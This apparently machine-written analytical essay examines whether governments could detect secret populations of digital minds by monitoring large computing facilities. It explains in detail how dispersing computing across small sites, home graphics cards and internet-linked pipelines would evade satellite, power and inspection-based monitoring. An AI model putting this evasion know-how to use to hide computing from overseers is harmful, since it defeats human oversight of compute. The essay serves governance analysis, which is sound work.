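# Dispersed computing and the detection of hidden digital populations

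## Why detection looks for large facilities

A digital mind is a mind that runs as a computation on hardware instead of in a brain. Examples would include a brain emulation, which is a working software copy of a particular brain, and an AI system that has experiences. A digital population is a large number of these minds run by one operator, or by several people under one plan. Some philosophers want to prevent or limit the creation of digital minds, at least for now, and a government that tried to do this would need a way to find populations run in secret. The obvious way is to look for the computers. People who work on AI governance have already proposed methods for this, because they have spent years on the related problem of finding secret AI projects. Much of their work concerns big data centres, but an operator might spread the same computing across many small sites.

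### Minds, populations and the long reflection

Nobody knows whether digital minds are possible. In *Digital Minds*, Mogensen, Saad and Butlin define one as a conscious individual whose psychological states come from an inorganic computer, and they acknowledge that some theories of consciousness rule this out. For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 researchers and forecasters. The median answers were a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle, a 20% chance that someone creates one by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2050. They warn that their sample probably leans towards people who already take the subject seriously, so the figures mainly reflect the views of a small field. This section assumes, for the sake of argument, that some computations would be minds.

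Once the first digital minds exist, their numbers could rise quickly because software is easy to copy. The survey asked respondents to assume that the first digital mind is a machine-learning system built by 2040. The median respondent thought that within five years digital minds could together have as much capacity for welfare (for faring well or badly) as a billion humans. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) counts AI systems with outward traits such as stable goals, personality and general intelligence, whether or not they are conscious. Its median projection is 4.8 million such systems in 2030 and 1.3 billion in 2050. The projections for 2050 vary widely, with a mean nine times the median.

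One reason to hold back is the idea of a long reflection, a period in which humanity avoids irreversible steps while it works out what is worth doing. *Long reflection*, an encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, links the idea to the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill. They think humanity should first reduce existential risk, the risk of extinction or of a permanent ruin of its prospects, to an acceptable level, and then stop and think before it does anything grand. The entry also reports the objection that getting the risk that low would itself take large irreversible decisions, for instance about space or world government, which the reflection is supposed to precede. This is a serious problem for the long reflection as a timetable, but it matters less for digital minds, since one can want to delay a particular irreversible step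 without accepting the whole timetable.

Creating a vast number of new minds looks hard to reverse. The LessWrong post *Is there anything we can do* lists "the widespread design of new beings" among the developments likely to have extremely persistent effects. Minds that already exist may have claims of their own, and switching them off may amount to killing them. *Provisionally Preventive Digital Minds Governance*, an essay in favour of preventing digital minds only until certain conditions hold, says that a society that changed its mind after letting some in could stop making more, and would then protect the ones it had. One condition the essay gives for possibly ending the prevention is endorsement by a deliberation that helps to set civilisation's long-term course, which is roughly the purpose of the long reflection. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* similarly argues for laws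 that lapse unless renewed, and gives the rights of AIs as an example of a question nobody is yet wise enough to settle permanently.

A hidden population would wreck this arrangement. Its minds might suffer, or their operator might deceive, alter, copy and destroy them, and no outsider could object. The operator would also have decided alone a question that everyone else had agreed to leave open, and might gain a very large workforce as a result. Other parties who suspected this would have less reason to keep to the agreement themselves.

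*Three kinds of digital minds governance* says that prevention needs workable indicators of what counts as a digital mind, monitoring for the creation of systems that show them, and penalties or incentives to back this up. The monitoring does not have to be perfect. *Does preventive digital minds governance require a ban* compares prevention to vaccination, which does a lot of good even where it fails to eradicate a disease. One mind on one machine in someone's basement will probably escape any search, so a monitoring regime should be judged by how large a population could escape it.

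### Some terms from computing

Developers first train an AI model and then run it. In training, computers process huge amounts of data to adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Running the finished model is called inference. A brain emulation may never be trained in this sense, but running one can be treated as inference here. The computing that a digital population needs is therefore mostly inference, which continues for as long as the minds do.

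A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and FLOP/s is the number of operations done each second. Regulators set thresholds for training in total FLOP. The EU's AI Act, for instance, puts extra duties on providers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The computing power needed to run a digital mind at a given speed is measured in FLOP/s.

The chips that do most of this work are accelerators, which perform the same operation on many numbers at once. The usual reference chip is Nvidia's H100. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives its peak as about 10^15 FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers, though real programs reach only a fraction of that. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one such chip. The unit counts arithmetic but leaves out how much memory the chips have and how well they exchange data, so a warehouse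 of gaming cards could match a cluster of H100s by this measure and still be useless for some of the same jobs.

Accelerator memory is the fast memory attached to the chip. A model's parameters normally have to be there while it runs, or the chip sits idle while they load. If a mind is too big for one chip's memory, several chips must share it, and the links between them affect how fast it runs. Bandwidth is how much data a link carries per second, and latency is how long a message takes to arrive. A link can have high bandwidth and still have high latency, as a lorry full of hard disks does. An operator with enough money can buy more bandwidth, but distance sets a minimum latency because no signal travels faster than light.

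### The argument for facility monitoring

Facility monitoring is detection aimed at large computing sites through their power use, heat, buildings and known owners. The case for relying on it against hidden populations runs like this:

1. A large digital population needs a lot of computing.
2. A lot of computing has to sit in one place.
3. Large computing sites are visible.
4. So investigators can find a large hidden population.

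How much computing a digital population needs depends on the kind of minds in it. For a human brain, Shiller adopts an estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s from Joe Carlsmith's survey of the evidence, which is the peak performance of one H100. A million brain-like minds running at human speed would then need a million H100-equivalents, and in practice several million, because real hardware doesn't reach its peak performance. Shiller also considers minds the size of a small language model, Llama 2 7B, which needs 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/s to read or write 100 tokens (word fragments) a second. A million of those would need about 1,400 H100s at peak. The two figures differ by a factor of about 700, and both rest on guesses about what it takes to be a mind. It seems safe to say that a large population of brain-like minds needs a lot of computing, but a population of very small minds would need a lot only if it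 numbered many millions.

Sastry and colleagues describe an AI supercomputer as having tens of thousands of chips, drawing up to dozens of megawatts and filling a building the size of several football fields. It needs industrial cooling, a grid connection and permits, and it can cost billions of dollars. Those numbers date from early 2024, and the biggest sites have grown considerably since. Satellites can photograph such a facility in both visible light and infrared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists other sources of evidence, including the records of companies that supply data centres, news stories and social media posts about construction, and on-site inspections of suspicious sites. Electricity data can fill some of the gaps. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of enforcement methods, notes that a site that looks like a normal building may still draw an abnormal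 amount of power, though investigators need the utility's help to see it.

Somebody might still hide a data centre underground, under water or inside another industrial plant. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says its methods "would struggle" with a site hidden by careful operators. Sastry and colleagues noted that underground data centres exist, but that nobody had yet demonstrated an underground AI supercomputer.

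A bigger weakness is that finding a building does not show what its computers are doing. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, observes that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling, and that no published study gives the rate of false alarms. A site running permitted AI systems might look the same from the air as one running forbidden minds. Facility monitoring can therefore provide a list of places to inspect, which is still very useful if the list is short and every large population has to be at one of the sites on it.

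The list may get harder to draw up as chips improve. Shiller estimates that their energy efficiency improves by around 40% a year. If that lasted for a decade, the same population would need about a thirtieth of the power, and a long reflection could go on for much longer than a decade. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty on AI development, says that monitoring becomes more difficult the longer AI capabilities advance before such an agreement takes effect.

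### Where dispersal breaks the argument

The claim that large amounts of computing have to sit in one place comes from AI training. Chips that train a model together traditionally have to exchange results constantly, so developers put them in one building and connect them with very fast links. Sastry and colleagues write that governing AI through computing power works better when using a large amount of it requires a large data centre, because large data centres are fewer, more expensive and easier to detect. In February 2024 they still considered it technically infeasible to train models by linking gaming cards on a massive scale, but they expected better methods to let developers split a training run across several smaller sites.

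*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reports that start-ups had already trained models of around 10 billion parameters on chips on different continents, over ordinary internet connections. Those models did worse on tests than others of their size. The start-ups used low-communication training, in which distant machines train independently for many steps between exchanges of compressed updates.

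The claim that the computing must happen in one place is even weaker for a digital population, which need not involve a shared training run. The chips that run one mind may have to sit close together, but separate minds can run far apart unless somebody wants them to share a world or work on the same task. Sastry and colleagues estimate that one copy of a trained model needs perhaps a few dozen chips, and they say that this makes it extremely difficult to detect which computers are running the copies. As Shiller notes, an operator may still prefer a large site because it is easier to keep the chips busy there. But a large site isn't required, and an operator with something to hide may be willing to pay more to use smaller ones.

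People who design limits on AI development have run into the same problem. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could keep the ability to restrain AI, considers a regime based on limiting training. But it adds that if someone had already created catastrophically dangerous systems, inference would also need monitoring, even on small clusters able to run them. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) aims to exclude consumer computers from monitoring, except where advanced models have spread or dangerous activities need very little computing. A hidden digital population would fall into these cases because its software would already exist and only need to be run.

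Dispersal does not affect the rest of the argument. A million minds need as many operations per second in a thousand buildings as in one. Kryś and colleagues note that the new training methods change how developers can use computing power but do not reduce the amount they need. Large sites also remain as visible as before. An operator would have to run smaller, fewer or slower minds to need less computing, or bury a large site to hide it. An operator who disperses the computing does neither, but has no large site to find. An investigator who has checked every large data centre in the world can therefore no longer infer that there is no large population.

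It helps to see how little else changes. Sastry and colleagues give four properties that make computing power a good handle for governing AI:

- It is detectable, because large-scale AI work takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity.
- It is excludable: whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, which is much harder with data or with a published algorithm.
- It is quantifiable, since inspectors can count chips and look up their performance.
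- Its supply chain is concentrated. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands builds.

Of the properties that make computing power governable, only detectability depends heavily on the size of the site. A chip in a small office comes from the same factory as a chip in a giant data centre, and an inspector who finds it can count it just as well. Excludability is a mixed case, because keeping a chip from a buyer is easier than taking back millions that people already have at home. Most of what makes computing power governable belongs to the chips rather than the buildings, so alternatives to facility monitoring start with the chips, for example by registering them and requiring owners to report holdings above a threshold.

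### Three forms of dispersal

Dispersal can mean at least three things. One owner might split a workload among several medium-sized data centres. AI companies already do this openly, largely because it is hard to get enough electricity in a single location, and Kryś and colleagues name OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as models trained that way. One owner might instead use a great many small sites, each drawing power in a way that, according to *How to Catch a GPU*, outsiders could not distinguish from a hotel or a supermarket. Or thousands of people might contribute their own machines. Folding@home, which used volunteers' computers to simulate proteins, had about 280,000 graphics chips at its peak and was the first pool of computers to pass 10^18 FLOP/s. Kryś and colleagues caution that AI is a very different workload, so the figure shows the scale that volunteers can reach but is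 weak evidence of how many minds they could host.

Policy writers often use "distributed" and "decentralised" interchangeably, but Kryś and colleagues propose separate definitions. Distributed computing happens at several distant sites under a central coordinator, while decentralised computing has no central coordinator and uses machines that many owners contribute. The distinction applies to running minds as well as to training models. Kryś and colleagues sort cases by the number of parties and the number of locations. xAI's Grok 3 involved one party at one location, and GPT-4.5 involved one party at many locations. INTELLECT-1, which the start-up Prime Intellect trained with outside contributors, involved many parties at many locations.

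This scheme counts both one-owner forms as distributed, whether the owner has four sites or four thousand. The difference matters a great deal in a search from the air, because four medium sites may all be on the inspection list, while four thousand small ones almost certainly are not.

The decentralised end is blurry too. Kryś and colleagues say that no training network had fully done away with central control by mid-2025, although some aim to. In a fully decentralised network, the machines would coordinate directly with one another, newcomers could join without approval, and the network would rearrange itself when a machine dropped out. Folding@home's organisers, by contrast, handed out the work from their own servers. The difference matters to investigators because a coordinator has to know which machines are taking part, and so keeps records that a court can demand, while a network without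 a coordinator may have no such records.

However, a single owner can hide the work more easily. Thousands of contributors cannot all keep a secret, though they might not know what their machines were computing. A firm with many small sites can limit the knowledge to a few employees and still have no building that stands out. On secrecy alone, this arrangement looks like the hardest of the three for facility monitoring to detect.

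## What one digital mind needs from a single site

An operator can spread a thousand minds across a thousand buildings, but each mind still needs enough hardware in one place to run. The hosting unit is the smallest set of closely connected hardware that can run one digital mind at a stated speed. If the hosting unit is a single graphics card, an operator could spread minds across ordinary homes. If it is a hall with 20,000 chips, even one mind needs the kind of building that satellites can identify.

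For this reason the size of the hosting unit, more than the size of the population, decides how far a population can disperse. Suppose a monitoring regime reliably finds every site above a certain size. If the hosting unit is larger than that, the regime will find a population of any size, because even the smallest possible piece of it is visible. If the hosting unit is smaller, the operator can keep every site below the limit and open more sites as the population grows. A population ten times as large then needs ten times as many sites, but none of them is any easier to see from the air. (The operator does have to buy ten times as many chips, which leaves traces of other kinds.)

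### Communication inside a mind and between minds

Separate minds can run far apart because they exchange far less data than the parts of one mind do.

In *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, Lu, Du and colleagues (2022) simulated a network of 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain has. At the lowest activity level they reported, each neuron fired about seven times a second, which produced some 600 billion spikes a second across the network. Each spike had to reach several hundred other neurons on average. Many of those neurons were on other chips, and each chip had to wait for spikes from elsewhere before it could finish each step of the simulation.

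A language model has a similar problem when it is too big for one chip. It passes each token through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer needs the output of the one before. If the chips split every layer between them, they have to combine their partial results for each layer. A model with 60 layers that writes 100 tokens a second would need at least 6,000 of these exchanges every second, and slow links would leave the chips idle most of the time.

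By comparison, two minds can converse over a very slow connection. A person speaks about 150 words a minute, which is around 15 bytes of text a second, and a delay of a tenth of a second hardly matters. Sharing a virtual world takes more data, but online games already let players on different continents do this.

If an operator wanted minds that constantly read one another's internal states, however, the group would need the same fast links as a single mind and would count as one large hosting unit for detection. Very fast minds would also find conversation over long distances difficult. To a mind running at a thousand times human speed, a delay of a tenth of a second would feel like 100 seconds, though it could still exchange written messages.

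### Memory and speed for a language model

How much memory does a mind based on a language model need? The sum is simple:

memory = parameters × bytes per parameter + working memory

Developers usually store parameters as 16-bit numbers, which take up two bytes each. After training, they can round the parameters to 4 bits, or half a byte, often with only a modest loss of quality. At 4 bits, 32 billion parameters take up about 16 GB, and a trillion take up about 500 GB. Nvidia's RTX 5090, the top gaming card of 2025, has 32 GB of memory.

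A model needs memory for its working data as well as its parameters. Most of this working memory is the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for every token in the current text so that the model doesn't have to work them out again. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, estimated in *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year* (August 2025) that a model needs 0.54 bytes per parameter, plus about 7 GB for a cache of 8,000 tokens and about 2 GB for overheads. On those assumptions, the 32 GB card can hold a model of up to about 40 billion parameters, and its 24 GB predecessor can hold one of up to about 27 billion. The 32-billion-parameter model needs between 26 and 27 GB, so it fits only on the newer card.

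A mind with a longer memory needs more hardware. Eight thousand tokens is around 6,000 words, or 40 minutes of steady talk. Epoch AI notes that for 20,000 tokens the cache grows to about 16 GB, and the 32-billion-parameter model would no longer fit. At the same rate, a mind that kept a million tokens in its cache would need more than 800 GB for the cache alone. The requirement could be lower, since engineers have ways to shrink the cache and a mind could keep notes on a disk. But the hosting unit for a mind with a rich and continuous memory may still be considerably larger than the parameter count suggests.

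Minds that run on the same model can share one copy of the parameters, so each additional mind on a machine adds only its own cache. With a trillion-parameter model, the first mind takes 500 GB plus its cache, while the next might take only 10 or 20 GB. An operator who puts every mind on separate hardware needs another 500 GB for each one. Dispersing a population down to single hosting units is therefore possible but wasteful, and more so for bigger models.

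Memory also limits speed. To write a token, a chip normally has to read all the model's parameters from memory, so for one mind running alone:

maximum tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists the H100 with 80 GB of memory and a bandwidth of 3,350 GB a second. That bandwidth limits a model with 16 GB of parameters to 3,350 ÷ 16, or about 209 tokens a second. Real programs are slower because they also read the cache and do other work. A home card with half the bandwidth would have a limit of about 105 tokens a second, close to the 100 in Shiller's example of a small mind. Human speech runs at three or four tokens a second, so a mind on a home card could think a fair amount before each sentence and still keep up with a conversation.

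Many large models use a design called mixture of experts, in which each token needs only some of the parameters. These models read fewer bytes per token, so they run faster than other models of the same size. But all the parameters still have to be in memory, because different tokens need different ones.

The hosting unit depends on the stated speed because a slower mind can run on less hardware. The trillion-parameter model does not fit on a home graphics card, but a home computer could keep it on a drive and load it piece by piece. At 5 GB a second, reading the model's 500 GB takes 100 seconds for each token, so a 20-word sentence would take about 45 minutes. An operator who wanted work or company from the mind would certainly notice the delay, though the mind itself might not.

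A trillion-parameter mind needs a server to run at ordinary speeds. Nvidia's B200 chip has 180 GB of memory, according to SemiAnalysis, so four chips could hold the parameters with 220 GB to spare. A server that size would fit in a well-cooled cupboard.

### How good are the models that fit at home?

A home graphics card can clearly run some language models. It is harder to say whether it can run one that might be a mind, but one can at least ask how capable those models are.

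In a 2025 study, Epoch AI compared the best downloadable models that fit on one consumer graphics card with the best models overall. It fitted a trend line to each group's scores and measured the average time gap between the lines. The single-card models were 6.3 months behind on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, and a little over seven months behind on GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, two tests of knowledge and reasoning. They were 12.4 months behind on LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Epoch AI warned that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the gap in real use may be somewhat longer.

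The 2026 figures mostly cover open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) of any size. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best of these had trailed the best closed models by four months on average. *How far behind are open models?* puts the gap at 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. The private figure seems the better measure of the models' abilities.

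However, the leading open models have become too large to run on home hardware. The investor Tunguz lists two from July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 with 2.8 trillion parameters and a preview of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 with 2.4 trillion. At 4 bits per parameter, Kimi K3 needs about 1.4 TB of memory, more than 40 times what an RTX 5090 has. So even if the best open models are nearly as capable as closed ones, the models people can run at home may be much less capable.

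Home users have to wait for someone to build a smaller model with the same ability. In a talk published by AI Engineer (2026), a conference series, Ahmad Osman forecast that a future model as capable as the open model GLM 5.2 would run on a single RTX 5090 by late 2027, about 18 months later. He called this forecast conservative. If it is right, and the best open models are at least four months behind the frontier, home graphics cards now trail it by nearly two years, roughly double Epoch AI's highest figure from 2025. This estimate adds one speaker's guess to an average, so it deserves little weight, but it is plausible that the lag has grown, given how large the leading models have become.

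A lag of one or two years is short compared with a long reflection. If the first digital mind were a language model in a large data centre, a model with the same test scores might run on a home graphics card soon afterwards. The smaller model would not necessarily be a mind too. Epoch AI names distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one, as one reason small models improve so fast. A small model might learn to give the same answers without having whatever made the large one conscious, if anything did.

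### Brain emulation

The figures for brain emulations are far less certain and mostly far larger. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes simulations, which only have to produce the same outputs as the brain, from emulations, which have to produce them through the same internal causes at some chosen level of detail. That level determines how many computing resources an emulation needs, and nobody knows which level is enough.

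The best-known estimates of the computing power needed to emulate a human brain come from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. Zanichelli and colleagues report that these range from 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s, depending on how much biology the emulation includes. The low end is the peak performance of one H100. xAI's Colossus cluster had a theoretical peak of about 10^20 FLOP/s when it had 100,000 H100s, so the high end would take ten billion clusters of that size. Nobody would be able to run an emulation that detailed, whether openly or in secret.

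Zanichelli and colleagues narrow the question by costing two kinds of model:

- The simpler one treats each neuron as a single point that collects charge, slowly leaks it and fires when the charge passes a threshold. Its synapses, the connections between neurons, respond to each spike with a brief rise and fall.
- The more complex one divides each neuron into five compartments and tracks the flow of ions through its membrane in each. Its synapses also grow stronger or weaker for a short time as they are used.

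The results depend much more on the animal than on the choice between these models. One modern graphics chip could simulate a fruit fly's brain. A mouse brain would probably need a small cluster. A human brain would need a very large one, though Zanichelli and colleagues think systems like Colossus could simulate it.

Both models leave out glial cells (the brain's other main type of cell), chemicals that adjust whole regions at once, and long-term changes to synapses. An emulation built this way could not form new memories. If a mind must be able to learn, these estimates are too low. An emulation may also need a simulated body to send it sensations and carry out its movements, which would raise the requirements further.

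On the report's website, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain takes 1–2 TB of memory and 5–10 petaFLOP/s (a petaFLOP/s is 10^15 FLOP/s). A human brain takes 1–3 PB (1,000–3,000 TB) and about 10 exaFLOP/s (10^19 FLOP/s). In *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), Schons converts these estimates to about 20 graphics chips for the mouse and 20,000 for the human, using the simplest neuron models.

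Ten exaFLOP/s is 10,000 times the 10^15 FLOP/s that Shiller adopts from Carlsmith for a human brain. Carlsmith estimated how much computing would be enough to do what a brain does, which may be much less than an emulation needs to copy how the brain does it. A million emulations would need a million H100s running at peak if each took 10^15 FLOP/s, but ten billion at 10 exaFLOP/s each, far more than the world has.

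### Why memory and links are the bottleneck

The number of chips in these estimates depends more on memory than on arithmetic. At peak performance, 10,000 H100s could do the calculations for a human brain, but holding 1–3 PB in memory takes 12,500 to 37,500, at 80 GB each. A mouse brain needs 5–10 chips for the arithmetic and 13–25 for the memory.

Lu and colleagues ran into this limit in their simulation. They used 14,012 graphics chips with 16 GB of memory each, and that memory determined how many neurons they could put on a chip. One second of brain time still took 65 to 119 seconds to compute, depending on how often the neurons fired. A mind running at that speed would live through three to six days in a year.

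The network was a rough model of a brain. Lu and colleagues estimated the wiring from scans of one author's brain, which are far too coarse to show individual connections. They gave each neuron in the cortex about 1,000 inputs, though they say the true number can be as high as 10,000, and they left out learning. The network isn't an emulation by the standard of Zanichelli and colleagues, which requires an accurate map of the synapses. It is better evidence about hardware than about minds, and a more faithful version would need more memory and more traffic between chips.

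Schons attributes the slow speed mainly to chips waiting for messages from other chips. Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Digital Twin Brain*, ran tests at different scales and similarly found that memory size, memory access speed and the links between chips were more limiting than raw computing power. They also found that the brain's uneven wiring makes the problem worse, because some chips have much more to send than others. A better way of assigning neurons to chips cut the heaviest traffic by up to half but did not remove the problem.

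Ordinary brain simulations update every neuron and synapse at fixed intervals, typically every 0.1 milliseconds. Light travels only 30 kilometres in that time, so parts of a simulated brain in distant cities could not exchange messages at every step and still keep up with real time, however much bandwidth the operator bought. A slower mind, or one that needs fewer exchanges, might work over longer links.

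Hardware trends have tended to tighten this bottleneck. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak computing speed has grown about threefold every two years, while memory bandwidth has grown 1.6-fold and the bandwidth of links between chips 1.4-fold. Over ten years, those rates multiply computing speed by roughly 240, memory bandwidth by 10 and link bandwidth by 5. The newest AI hardware may not follow this pattern. In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced an index that counts memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. Epoch found that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

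Several developments could shrink the hosting unit for an emulation:

- Chips with more memory. On B200s, the same 1–3 PB would need about 6,000 to 17,000 chips.
- Event-driven simulation, which updates a synapse only when a spike arrives. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this could cut the arithmetic by a few orders of magnitude, though the gain shrinks in dense, busy networks. The state of every synapse still has to be stored, so it saves less on memory.
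- Neuromorphic hardware, whose circuits imitate neurons. Intel's Hala Point system holds 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. It would take about 75 of these to match the neurons in the simulation by Lu and colleagues, and about 370 to match the synapses.
- Less detail. Andregg (2023), in *How Much Compute is Needed to Run a Human Brain Emulation?*, suggests that the job may be easier than people assume if copying the brain's circuits is enough.

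There is probably some time to see which of these matter. Schons's optimistic date for a first human emulation is the late 2040s, and the first one could easily come decades later. The main obstacle is a lack of biological data, so faster chips alone would not bring the date forward much.

### Which minds could live where

The table puts the estimates together. It assumes 4-bit parameters for the language models and the simplest neurons for the brains.

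| Kind of mind | Memory | Smallest likely host |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, 32 billion parameters | About 16 GB, plus about 9 GB to work in | One home graphics card |
| Fruit fly emulation | Within one modern graphics chip | A gaming computer |
| Language model, 1 trillion parameters | About 500 GB, plus cache | One server |
| Mouse emulation | 1–2 TB | About 20 chips in a small server room |
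| Human emulation | 1–3 PB | About 20,000 chips in a large cluster |

For monitoring, the main gap in the table is between the last row and the others. A human emulation at ordinary speed needs about as many chips as the AI supercomputers that Sastry and colleagues described, so each one would add another large building to the inspection list. Everything else in the table, including large language models and mouse brain emulations, could run in a normal office.

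Nobody knows which of these would have experiences. Schons, who led the work on brain emulation, says that the relationship between neurons firing and consciousness is not yet understood, and a good score on a reasoning test doesn't show whether a language model is conscious either. If only a detailed copy of a large brain would be conscious, facility monitoring would work very well, at least until the hosting unit shrinks. But if a fly's brain or a language model of modest size is enough, a single mind could run on equipment that people already keep at home. A government that wants to be cautious about small minds therefore has to mostly stop relying on finding buildings, before anyone can tell whether those minds exist.

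## Running one mind across several sites

A language model with a trillion parameters needs the memory of about 16 home graphics cards. Those cards would normally sit in one room, but they could be in 16 houses and exchange messages over the internet. Engineers have built several systems that work this way, mostly so that people without expensive hardware can use large models. A model runs more slowly when spread out like this, but if the operator accepts the lower speed, the hardware no longer has to be in one place. A search for sites big enough to hold a mind could therefore miss even a large one.

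### Splitting by layer and splitting within layers

Each layer of a language model turns one list of numbers, called an activation, into another. In pipeline parallelism, each machine holds a block of consecutive layers and forms one stage of the pipeline. With eight machines, the model writes a token like this:

1. The first machine turns the latest token into an activation and runs it through its own layers.
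2. It sends the result to the second machine, which runs the next block of layers, and so on down the line.
3. The eighth machine runs the last layers and picks the next token.
4. It sends that token back to the first machine, and the cycle starts again.

Each machine also stores the key-value cache (the record of the text so far) for its own layers, so the cache never has to be sent between machines. The activation does, but it is small. *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2026) puts it at 32.8 KB per token for Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, about the size of a small picture on a web page.

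Tensor parallelism splits every layer across all the machines, which have to combine their partial results before starting the next layer. Because the machines work at the same time, each token comes out sooner in a data centre than it would from a pipeline. But *Inference economics of language models* (2025) notes that the delay added by these exchanges depends on the number of layers, the number of exchanges per layer and the time each exchange takes. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and typically needs two exchanges for each, or 252 per token. At 40 ms each, they would take about ten seconds.

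Data centres can run one model across many chips because those chips exchange data thousands of times faster than machines at distant sites can. Xu and colleagues consider a system that writes a token every 10 to 25 ms and spends a tenth of that time on communication. Each exchange then has to finish in about 4 to 10 microseconds. A signal in optical fibre travels only about 2 km in 10 microseconds, so machines in different cities can't meet that limit. Mirzaei and Mitra (2026) found in *Characterizing Parallelism Strategies in LLM Inference* that communication could take up 30–40% of the time the model spent writing, even among chips with dedicated high-speed links.

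In practice, engineers combine the two methods. Meta runs Llama 3.1 405B on two servers with eight H100s each, splitting each layer across the cards within a server and dividing the stack of layers between the servers. *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes BloomBee, which does the same over the internet and uses tensor parallelism only between cards in the same machine.

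A mixture-of-experts model can also be split by putting different experts on different machines. The activation then has to travel to the chosen experts and back in every layer that has experts, so over the internet this is nearly as bad as tensor parallelism. An operator would do better to keep all the experts of a layer together.

### The time for one token

For a single mind on a pipeline, the sum is:

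time per token = computing time at every stage + delay on every link

delay on a link = latency + data sent ÷ bandwidth

Suppose the pipeline has eight stages, each on its own machine, and each message takes 40 ms to arrive. Each token requires eight hops, seven from one machine to the next and one back to the first, so it spends 8 × 40 = 320 ms in transit. The mind can therefore produce at most about three tokens a second, roughly the speed of human speech, however fast the chips are.

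Bandwidth matters much less than delay. A 32.8 KB activation takes under 3 ms to cross a 100 Mbit/s connection and about 13 ms at 20 Mbit/s, the low end of the range that Chen and colleagues give for home connections. Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues measured both effects in *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (2023), running BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, on three servers. When they cut the bandwidth from 1,000 to 100 Mbit/s, the speed fell only from 1.71 to 1.66 tokens a second. When they also raised the round-trip delay from under 5 ms to 100 ms, it fell to 1.23.

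The model sends more data between sites at once when it reads than when it writes, because it processes many tokens of a text together and must send an activation for each. Even so, a 100 Mbit/s link can carry activations for about 380 tokens a second, which is faster than any person reads.

A pipeline runs faster with fewer stages placed closer together. At 10 ms per hop, the eight-stage example can produce at most about 12 tokens a second. In *PARALLAX*, Tong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built a scheduler that gives each copy of a model as few stages as it can and keeps them all in one region. In their tests, it handled 1.58 times as many requests on average as HexGen, an earlier system, and up to 3.6 times as many.

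Speculative decoding also speeds up generation by reducing the number of trips through the pipeline. A small model on the first machine guesses the next several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one trip, keeping those before the first wrong one. If the large model always picks its most likely token, the text is the same as it would be without the guesses. Berenbaum and Venkatachalam (2026), in *Pre-Compiled Pipeline Shards for Distributed LLM Inference on Intel AI PC Fleets*, tried this with a 70-billion-parameter model split between four PCs. Using ten guesses per trip raised the speed from 1.74 to 5.42 tokens a second.

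The gain from guessing depends on how predictable the text is and on the bandwidth of the links, since every guess adds an activation to each message. Chen and colleagues found that with 32 texts in progress, guessing stopped helping when bandwidth fell to somewhere between 500 and 250 Mbit/s.

The trillion-parameter model would need about 20 home cards, allowing some room for the cache. With each card in a different house and 40 ms per hop, a token would spend 0.8 seconds in transit. The model would generate at most 1.25 tokens a second, or nearly four if guessing helped as much as it did on the four PCs. Even the lower speed would be about a hundred times as fast as one home computer loading the model from a drive.

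### Why a population loses less than a single mind

While one machine works on a mind's token, the other machines have nothing to do for that mind. They can work on other minds instead. Mirzaei and Mitra give the total time for W tokens from different texts in a pipeline with P stages as:

total time = (W + P − 1) × time per stage

With eight stages, one token takes eight stage-times. A hundred tokens, one from each of a hundred minds, take 107 stage-times, compared with 800 if they ran one after another.

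Time in transit can be used in the same way. Suppose each of the eight machines needs 10 ms of computing per token and each hop takes 40 ms. A token takes 80 + 320 = 400 ms, so one mind runs at 2.5 tokens a second and keeps each machine busy 2.5% of the time. Forty minds could take turns on the same machines. Each would still run at 2.5 tokens a second, but together they would produce 100 tokens a second and keep every machine busy all the time. The real total could be higher, because a chip that has read its parameters from memory can use them on several minds' tokens at once.

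Borzunov and colleagues measured something close to this with BLOOM on ten RTX 3090 gaming cards. A single user got 1.65 tokens a second, and ten simultaneous users got 1.17 each, so total output rose about sevenfold while each user lost less than a third of the speed. On slower links, with 100 Mbit/s connections and a 100 ms round trip, ten users got only 0.34 tokens a second each. Ten users were probably too few to keep the machines busy during the longer waits, and the software may have wasted some time too.

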